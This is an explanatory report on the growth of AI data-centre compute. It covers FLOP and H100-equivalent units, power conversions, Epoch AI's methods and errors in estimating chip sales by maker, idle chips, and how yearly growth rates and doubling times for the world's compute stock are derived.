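# The growth of AI data-centre compute and what it means for forecasting and governance

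## AI chips, data centres and the units used to count compute

Compute is the capacity of computers to do arithmetic. In artificial intelligence, almost all of it comes from specialised processors called AI chips, or accelerators. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to build AI models and run them for customers. The combined power of the world's AI chips is many times greater than it was in 2022. Forecasters use that growth to predict what AI will be able to do, and governments have begun to write rules that depend on how much compute went into a model or that limit who may buy the chips.

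People began tracking compute closely with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI argued that compute was unusually easy to quantify, unlike progress in algorithms and data, and that using more compute seemed to improve performance predictably.

### What the chips do and what surrounds them

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the products and repeats this through many layers. Training, which sets the parameters, uses the same arithmetic, but the computer also measures how far the model's output was from the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

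Most of these multiplications can run in parallel. A laptop's main processor runs varied instructions quickly and largely in sequence, while an AI chip uses most of its circuitry to multiply and add thousands of pairs of numbers at once. The main families of AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The research group Epoch AI calculated in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform that many. A single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need roughly 40,000 years.

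Memory is the other reason to link chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, according to Nvidia. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen H100s just to hold it, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore split both the model and the training text across many chips, which must keep exchanging results. A chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data from the others, so the links matter nearly as much as the chips. Nvidia's own connection between H100s carries 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as the standard connector on the same chip. Google links up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation TPUs into a "pod", according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

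In a data centre, AI chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and storage, and network switches connect the racks of servers. One common Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release that heat. The electricity comes from the grid, gas turbines on the site or both, usually with diesel generators in reserve.

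### Operations, and operations per second

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication, and a count of FLOP measures the work done, for example in a training run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or data centre can do each second, which measures its capacity. The two units are related in the same way as kilowatt-hours and kilowatts.

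The rate turns into the total as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Take 100,000 H100s running for 100 days. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. Developers of leading models generally train without it, so the usable peak is half as high, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice; 40% is a reasonable assumption. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The product is

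100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. Chips lose time waiting for memory or for other chips, and a run on 100,000 of them will also lose time to breakdowns. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation for GPUs in its 2018 analysis and warned that estimates of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

If a developer has published a model's design, analysts can check the estimate by counting operations. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, and training on an example takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it, because the computer must also work backwards through the layers to find the corrections. Multiplying the operations per example by the number of training examples and the number of passes through them gives the total without a guess about utilisation. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition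 model trained on two graphics chips in five to six days, OpenAI got answers within 10% of each other by the two methods, at roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The run in the example above is about 700 million times larger. Leading developers now publish few of these details, and most figures for their training compute are outside estimates.

### Number formats

The speed of 10^15 FLOP/s holds only for 16-bit numbers. A number format sets how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats, again without sparsity. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones as they learned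 how little precision their models need, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shrink them further.

The usual way of counting compute does not show this move to lower precision. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication once, whatever its precision, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has the same count in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days for that run in 16-bit arithmetic and about 73 days in 8-bit.

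Number formats also change how chips compare. By Google's figures, the TPUv7 is 2.5 times as fast as the previous generation in 16-bit arithmetic and five times as fast in 8-bit floating point, because the older chip gained no speed from the smaller format. Nvidia's B200 is about the same speed as the TPUv7 at 8 bits but about twice as fast at 4 bits, because it has a built-in 4-bit format. The TPUv7 has none, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes.

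### The H100-equivalent

A new AI chip may do several times the work of an old one, so simply counting the world's chips would be misleading. The common solution is to express every chip as a multiple of the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of chip deliveries that draws largely on company revenues and analysts' estimates. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion to get the chip's value in H100-equivalents, or H100e. It uses 8-bit figures because the leading laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and serving users.

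The TPUv7, at 4,614 trillion operations per second, comes to about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, comes to 0.66, so it takes about one and a half of them to make one H100e. A mixed fleet then converts like this:

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 100,000 | 2.33 | 233,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 150,000 | 0.66 | 98,000 |
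| Whole fleet | 350,000 | | 431,000 |

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent (H100e) an imperfect proxy. The unit is based only on a chip's specified arithmetic speed and ignores memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and a memory read speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35. Each chip still counts as one H100e because their arithmetic speeds are the same.

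Leaving out memory speed is a serious omission for some work. When a model writes a reply, the chip has to read the parameters from memory for each new word or word fragment, and for a single user it performs only two operations with each parameter. The H100 can do about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one 8-bit parameter, so it would have to serve about 300 requests at once to keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy. With fewer requests, the H200 would be about 40% faster than the H100, although the two chips have the same rating. Training is much less affected because the chip processes many words at once and uses each parameter many times per reading.

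The unit also leaves out the links between chips. On paper, each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack counts as about 2.5 H100s. When the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how fast the hardware served AI models, the GB200 rack reached up to 55 times the performance of the H100. That is a best case, and software contributes to such results, but no plausible correction brings 55 down to 2.5. Although H100e totals are a fair guide to how much training a fleet could support, they are a poor guide to how many users it could serve. Epoch AI's *AI chips* now lists a separate index for serving capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

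### Gigawatts

Companies often announce a data centre's electrical power without describing the chips inside, so the gigawatt (a billion watts) is the other common unit of compute. Converting gigawatts to other units of compute takes some care because a single site has at least three power figures.

The smallest measure of a site's power is the rated power of its AI chips alone, which is 700 watts for an H100 and about 1,200 for each chip in a GB200 rack. In a GB200 server, the processors, memory and networking raise the total by a factor of 1.53. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add another 14%, giving the site's "IT power". Cooling, lighting and electrical losses then multiply that by about 1.4. Epoch AI combines the three factors into 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, so only about 41% of the power entering the site reaches the AI chips. For Amazon and Google, which run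 more efficient buildings, Epoch AI normally uses 1.2 instead of 1.4, which lowers the overall multiple to 2.1. As a rule of thumb, a site therefore draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or a little more. H100 servers have higher overheads, so the 100,000 H100s in the training example, with a combined rating of 70 megawatts, need about 145 megawatts of IT power and between 175 and 205 for the whole site.

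A gigawatt also supports more compute with each generation of chips. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one gigawatt of IT power supports about 690,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1.2 million if they are GB200s. Leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a fleet's compute grows faster than its power.

All these figures describe capacity. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Actual consumption is lower because of idle time and maintenance. According to Epoch AI, large AI sites typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity.

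### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use their chips for final training runs, research experiments and inference. Final training runs produce the models that developers release. Research experiments include tests of ideas on smaller models, trial runs of parts of the final training run, and failed attempts. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

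A single use of a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute than training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a typical chatbot reply takes around 100 trillion (10^14) operations. The training run worked out above uses as much compute as 3.5 trillion such replies, or about 3,500 for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. With that many users, the total compute used for inference soon rivals that used for training. AI agents use more compute per task than chatbots because they read and write far more.

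Experiments are easy to overlook because nobody outside the company sees them. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Less than a quarter of the $5 billion went to final training runs. Training a released model therefore accounts for only a small fraction of its developer's compute spending that year. Much of the hardware can also switch between uses, so it is impossible to tell from a chip count alone how much training is going on.

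### From yearly growth to doubling time

Some sources report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T months it has grown by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling every 9.1 months, and 3.3 times a year means doubling every 7.0 months. The 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported in 2018 means growth of about 11.5 times a year.

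Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. Over three years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies a quantity by 16, while growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies it by 36. Readers therefore need to know which quantity a growth rate describes. The 2.5 figure is Epoch AI's (2026) growth rate since 2024 for additions, meaning the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. The stock, meaning the total computing power of all AI chips delivered so far, can grow faster or slower than additions, as can the largest single site or the largest training run.

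## Estimating how many AI chips exist

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. Nvidia reports revenue rather than unit sales, Google and Amazon have used most of their chips in their own data centres, and analysts disagree about Huawei's output. Any figure for the world's stock of AI chips is therefore an estimate based on company accounts, prices and occasional remarks by executives.

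The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI has since raised the figure to about 20 million. The database now covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. The estimation method varies by company because each discloses different information.

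### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia publishes its revenue from data-centre "compute", which covers chips and servers but leaves out most networking equipment. In the fiscal year to January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud rental, then splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. It divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate how many were sold.

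Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export rules. In 2024 it brought in about $13.3 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue. Epoch AI's central estimate of its price that year is $12,200. Dividing the revenue by this price gives about 1.1 million chips.

$13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.1 million chips

Reuters reported that analysts estimated 2024 shipments at about 1 million. The match is encouraging, but Epoch AI also used that report when it chose the price.

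Prices are the weakest input. Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips and large buyers negotiate discounts, so Epoch AI relies on press reports and analysts' estimates. It estimates that the average H100 cost $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and the average H100 or H200 cost $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips alone. But other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, appear to assemble most of the servers, and Epoch AI thinks the other components make up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

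### Checking the Nvidia estimate

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue attributes about $126 billion to the same chips. At $25,000 each, that revenue would correspond to 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would correspond to 4.2 million.

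Several things could explain the missing $26 billion. Server components would account for about $13 billion if they made up as much as 10% of the revenue, though Huang's total arguably should include them too. Nvidia also sold a lesser data-centre chip, the L40, whose sales Epoch AI treats as zero for simplicity. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. That still leaves roughly $10 billion unexplained. Huang may have rounded $110 billion down to $100 billion, or Epoch AI may have counted revenue from the older A100, the newer Blackwell chips or software as Hopper revenue.

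Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is within 8% of Huang's figure, partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model with that figure in mind. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which left the total close to what it was before the fix.

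Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is a better test of the model. Huang gave a figure of 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so this equals 3 million chips. The model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the total for both generations is 10.7 million H100e in the model and 11.5 million by Huang's figures, a gap of 7%. Nvidia supplies well over half of the world's AI compute, so if Huang's numbers are right, the estimated world total is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

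### Google and AMD

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that handles the physical design and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google pays Broadcom for the finished chips, and Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Custom AI chips made up 65 to 70% of that, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $987 million, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives about $12 billion for 2025.

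No one outside the two companies knows the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and circuit board, plus Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a cost of $5,000 and a margin of 60%, the price is $12,500. Broadcom's executives have only hinted at the true margin, however, and the price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin or about $14,300 at 65%. Other estimates of the price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

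The mix of models matters even more. Google's $12 billion would buy about 2.9 million of the cheaper TPUv6e, at $4,100 each, or 1 million TPUv7s, at $12,000 each. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts to judge the mix. When it revised its assumptions in January 2026, mainly by assuming that Google switched to new models sooner, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. The mix is still changing quickly. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the total computing power shipped doubled.

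AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to other companies, combines revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors in its reports, but it did say that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. At $10,000 to $15,000 for that year's main model, $5 billion would have bought between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. For 2025, Epoch AI also had to estimate the AI chips' share of AMD's data-centre revenue, and its ranges for individual quarters fall between 25% and 53%.

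### How uncertain inputs become an interval

Epoch AI combines these ranges by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, favouring the more likely values, and calculates the number of chips. It repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 90% interval covers all but the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

AMD's third quarter of 2025 shows the effect. Epoch AI puts AI chip revenue at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion and the price of AMD's newest models at $22,000 to $30,000. Suppose that all of the revenue came from those models. The lowest revenue with the highest price gives 57,000 chips, and the highest revenue with the lowest price gives 109,000, a spread of 1.9 times. Random draws rarely combine two extremes, however. If each input range is itself a 90% interval, and the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a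 logarithmic scale, the spreads combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

ln(spread) = √[(ln 1.41)² + (ln 1.36)²] ≈ 0.46

The estimate therefore ranges from roughly 62,000 to 99,000 chips, a factor of about 1.6. Uncertainty about the mix of models widens this range further. According to Epoch AI, most intervals in the database span a factor of about two.

Adding up many quarters narrows the interval only if the errors are independent, and often they are not, since a price that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next. Sampling also cannot account for mistakes outside the input ranges, as the first estimate for Amazon showed.

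### Amazon: an estimate that missed

In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. They used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two data centres in Indiana and Mississippi, which Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic, held 1.3 million of these chips. They judged that this was about half of the total.

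On February 5, 2026, Amazon told investors that a little over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI, which had already called Trainium its least certain estimate, adopted Amazon's number in March. Its original estimate was 1.8 times too high, and the true number lay well outside its uncertainty range. The estimate had put too many chips at the sites it used and had assumed that those sites held only half of the total, and the two errors multiplied. Epoch AI now thinks the sites held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total.

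Better evidence was already available. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that about 1.1 million Trainium2s would be produced that year, based on the capacity TSMC had reserved to package them. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives about 1.4 million, which matches Amazon's figure. You et al. knew of the forecast but thought it was too low.

Epoch AI has since begun comparing its chip estimates with the supply of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-speed memory. The comparison accounts for manufacturing delays and for unsold chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It puts an upper limit on the number of chips shipped, because chipmakers cannot have shipped more than these supplies allow.

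The Amazon error had little effect on the world total. Removing 1.1 million Trainium2s lowers it by about 0.7 million H100e, or 5% of the stock Epoch AI had reported in January. The revised figure is probably a little low because it leaves out the newer Trainium3, of which Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 for 2025.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei publishes neither unit sales nor a usable revenue figure for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI combines other people's counts. For 2025 these came from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department, and they differ severalfold:

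| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | no figure | 300,000 | no figure |
| US Commerce Department | no figure | no figure | 200,000 |

Epoch AI uses estimates of 200,000 Huawei 910B chips and 600,000 of the more powerful 910C. It favours SemiAnalysis's figures over the Commerce Department's because they are based on far more detailed work. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei had been using imported memory and processor silicon from TSMC.

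The chips' speed is uncertain too. Published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes the chip is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. The resulting estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

That interval looks too narrow. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips covered all of Huawei's production, even a year's output made up entirely of 910Cs would come to only about 160,000 H100e. The interval allows for moderate errors in the counts Epoch AI chose, but gives almost no weight to the possibility that Epoch AI chose the wrong counts. This hardly affects the world total, since Huawei accounts for about 5% of the computing power sold in 2025, but it greatly affects estimates of how much compute China can make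 for itself.

Cambricon is an exception because its annual report gives unit sales, which were 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of these were small, cheap chips used outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. Each has roughly a quarter of an H100's rated speed, so together they amount to less than 30,000 H100e.

### Chips that no one has switched on

All these figures are meant to count chips that are delivered and ready to install. A delivered chip may still have to wait for a building, a power connection or cooling. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he has "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted in TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). In September 2026 Broadcom's Tan told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips but was unsure whether customers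 would deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), the technology critic Ed Zitron goes much further, arguing that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that buyers will take years to install. His main evidence is an investigation he and the Guardian published in August 2026. Internal documents showed about 2.2 million AI chips installed at Microsoft in mid-2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). That was half as many as experts had projected, according to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026). Microsoft called the Guardian's estimates inaccurate, and Zitron could not establish whether the count included chips set aside for OpenAI, one of Microsoft's largest customers.

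Zitron also cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity are for AI chips, which is close to the 1.993 gigawatts he calculates for the 2.2 million chips. His figure works out at about 906 watts per chip, between the rated power of an H100 (700 watts) and that of a chip in a GB200 rack (about 1,200), so it appears to leave out the servers and cooling. With those included, the same chips would need roughly 4 gigawatts. The two figures therefore conflict if Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts is the power of whole sites.

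A large idle share does not require delays of several years. Suppose that the delivered stock grows 2.5 times a year and every chip waits the same number of months before someone switches it on. The share in operation is then 2.5^(−months/12):

| Wait before operation | Share of delivered chips in operation |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 9 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 16% |

Even if half of Microsoft's chips were idle, an average wait of nine months would explain it. Delays of two years across the industry would leave only about one chip in six running, but roughly 1 million of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s were online at just two sites by the end of 2025. The stock of delivered chips probably overstates working compute substantially, but by much less than Zitron's argument implies.

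### Retired chips, missing makers and fiscal quarters

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped, though it expects a chip to last three to six years. Nvidia's revenue puts an upper limit on the resulting overcount. In the fiscal year to January 2023, its compute revenue of $11.3 billion would have bought about 920,000 A100s, or 0.3 million H100e. The next year's $38.9 billion would have bought about 1.3 million H100s. If all these chips were gone, a stock of 20 million H100e would shrink by only about 8%.

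Old chips are a small part of the total because sales have grown fast. If sales grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips more than four years old make up 2.5^(−4), or 2.6%, of all chips ever sold. With a growth factor of 1.3, they would make up 35%. If growth slows, the database will have to start subtracting retired chips.

By contrast, the database understates the total by leaving out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta has said it has installed "hundreds of thousands" of its chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The omission could soon become more serious. Microsoft plans to install enough of its Maia chips from 2027 to draw several gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft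 bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026).

Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters causes the least error. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October, so Epoch AI estimates sales for October to December by adding one-third of the quarter ending in October to two-thirds of the quarter ending in January. This assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. If sales grew smoothly at 2.5 times a year, the calendar figure would be about half a percent too high. The error is larger when a maker launches a new chip in the middle of a quarter, but it only affects which quarter some chips are counted in, not the total.

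### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

An estimate of the number of chips can be far from the true level and still give the right growth rate. If Epoch AI overstated every price by 20% in every year, its chip counts would all be 17% too low, but the ratio of one year's count to the next would be correct. A constant delay between delivery and installation doesn't change the growth rate either, as long as growth is steady, because the number of chips installed follows the number delivered a few months behind.

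Errors that change over time distort growth estimates. If price estimates were right in 2024 but 20% too high in 2026, a measured growth rate of 2.5 times a year would really be 2.7. Longer installation delays could have a bigger effect. If the wait grew from six months to twelve over a year, the working stock would grow only 1.6 times while the delivered stock grew 2.5 times. For forecasting AI progress, the most important question in the dispute over idle chips is whether these delays are getting longer, and a single count at one company cannot settle it.

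Some of the apparent growth between 2023 and 2024 arises because the database began counting more chip makers. Its figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others. Huawei alone adds 180,000 H100e in 2024, although it had sold chips before then.

The choice of unit can matter more than any of these errors. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li weighted the same chip sales by how fast each chip can run AI agents. Measured that way, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

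## How fast the world total is growing

The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's chip sales table lists the AI chips sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. Adding up the quarters gives this record, in millions of H100e:

| Period | Additions | Stock at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| January to September 2025 | 9.7 | 16.5 |

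The early rows are too low because the table leaves out chips sold before 2022. The later rows are a few percent too high because the table predates the correction to Amazon's numbers. Even so, chip makers delivered more computing power in the first nine months of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

By the end of 2025 the stock had reached roughly 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about three times the level a year earlier. Epoch AI's January 2026 total of "over 15 million" appears to cover sales up to about September 2025, so most of the difference between the two figures comes from one more quarter of deliveries.

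Some of these chips were still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the wait is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. This is some evidence that delays are not getting longer everywhere, though it comes from one company. Nvidia may also record a sale before a company like CoreWeave receives the hardware, which would make the full delay from sale to operation longer than the installation time.

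Additions to the world's stock of AI compute were growing 2.5 times a year when Epoch AI last measured them. Extrapolating from the end-2025 figures at that rate gives an estimated stock of about 40 million H100e at the end of September 2026 and about 50 million at the end of the year.

### Three published doubling times

Epoch AI has published doubling times of 10, 7 and 9 months for AI compute. They differ in what they measure and when they start:

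| Doubling time | Growth per year | Quantity | Chip makers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.3× | Stock | Nvidia only | Since 2019 |
| 7 months | 3.3× | Quarterly additions | All in the database | Since 2022 |
| 9 months | 2.5× | Quarterly additions | All in the database | Since 2024 |

Epoch AI calculated the 7-month figure by fitting an exponential trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, although it described the result as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock. The 9-month figure, from You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also describes quarterly sales. Epoch AI's 7-month doubling time for the largest single data centre is a separate quantity.

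The start date explains most of the gap between the doubling times of 7 and 9 months. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that additions have grown about 2.5× a year since. One year at 6× and then a year and three-quarters at 2.5×, to September 2025, multiplies additions by about 30. That averages 3.4× a year, almost exactly the January figure. If the fit starts in 2024, the January table also gives a slower rate of 2.7× a year, or a doubling every 8.3 months.

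Epoch AI gave its 3.3× figure a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, which excludes 2.5×. But the interval accounts only for scatter around a constant growth rate, and growth was not constant. A fit that starts in 2022 averages the surge with the period after it, so it is a poor guide to the next few years even though it describes the past reasonably well.

Two quirks of the January data also affect the 3.3× figure. The last quarter, the fourth of 2025, contains only about a month of sales by Nvidia and Google. Including it in the fit gives growth of about 3.4× a year, and leaving it out gives about 3.9×, so the unfinished quarter may have pulled the published figure down. The late entry of AMD, Amazon and Huawei into the data has the opposite effect, making growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI expected this effect to be minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production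 at the start of 2024, but its own table shows them with 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Fitting only Nvidia and Google over the complete quarters gives about 3.5× a year.

Epoch AI based the older 10-month figure on the accumulated computing power of Nvidia's chips, which responds more slowly than new additions when growth changes. The figure also covers several years before the 2023 surge.

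### How the stock lags behind additions

The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the beginning plus the year's additions, ignoring retired chips. Its growth is therefore

growth of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year).

If additions grow by the same factor every year for long enough, the stock comes to grow by that factor too. When the growth rate of additions changes, the stock's growth rate takes several years to match it, because the stock still includes chips from the earlier period.

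Suppose that additions have grown 6× a year for a long time and reach 100 units in year 0. The previous years' additions were 16.7, 2.8 and so on, which brings the stock to 120 units. From then on, additions grow only 2.5× a year:

| Year | Additions | Stock at the end | Growth of additions | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 6.0× | 6.0× |
| 1 | 250 | 370 | 2.5× | 3.1× |
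| 2 | 625 | 995 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 3 | 1,563 | 2,558 | 2.5× | 2.6× |

Growth in the stock slows mostly in the first year, but it stays above the new growth rate for two or three years. The lag is longer if the change happens from one quarter to the next, because additions in the first few quarters start from the high level that the fast growth had reached, so the yearly total of additions is also slow to show the change. Calculated by quarter, the same example gives stock growth of 3.6×, 2.8× and 2.6×.

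The real figures for 2025 fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, while additions were 2.7 times as large as in 2024. The doubling time calculated from the stock alone is 7.6 months, compared with 8.4 months for additions.

The world's stock of computing power would keep growing quickly for some time even if yearly additions stopped growing. If chip makers sold only as much computing power as the year before, after a long period of 2.5× yearly growth in the stock, the stock would still grow 1.6× that year. It would grow 1.4× and 1.3× in the next two years if sales stayed flat.

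### More chips or better chips

Additions can grow because makers sell more chips or because each chip is faster. Nvidia has the longest record in Epoch AI's table, and comparing its third quarters avoids the problem of makers entering the data partway through:

| Third quarter of | Nvidia chips sold | Average H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 0.33 | 74,000 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 0.86 | 343,000 |
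| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 0.78 | 832,000 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2.30 | 2,373,000 |

Over the three years, the number of chips grew 1.7× a year and their average speed grew 1.9× a year, so total computing power grew 3.2× a year. No single year was much like that average. In the year to the third quarter of 2023, the H100 was replacing the older A100, and average speed grew 2.6× while unit sales grew 1.8×. A year later, Nvidia was selling 2.7× as many chips, but their average speed had fallen by 9% because a quarter of them were H20s, the slower model for China.

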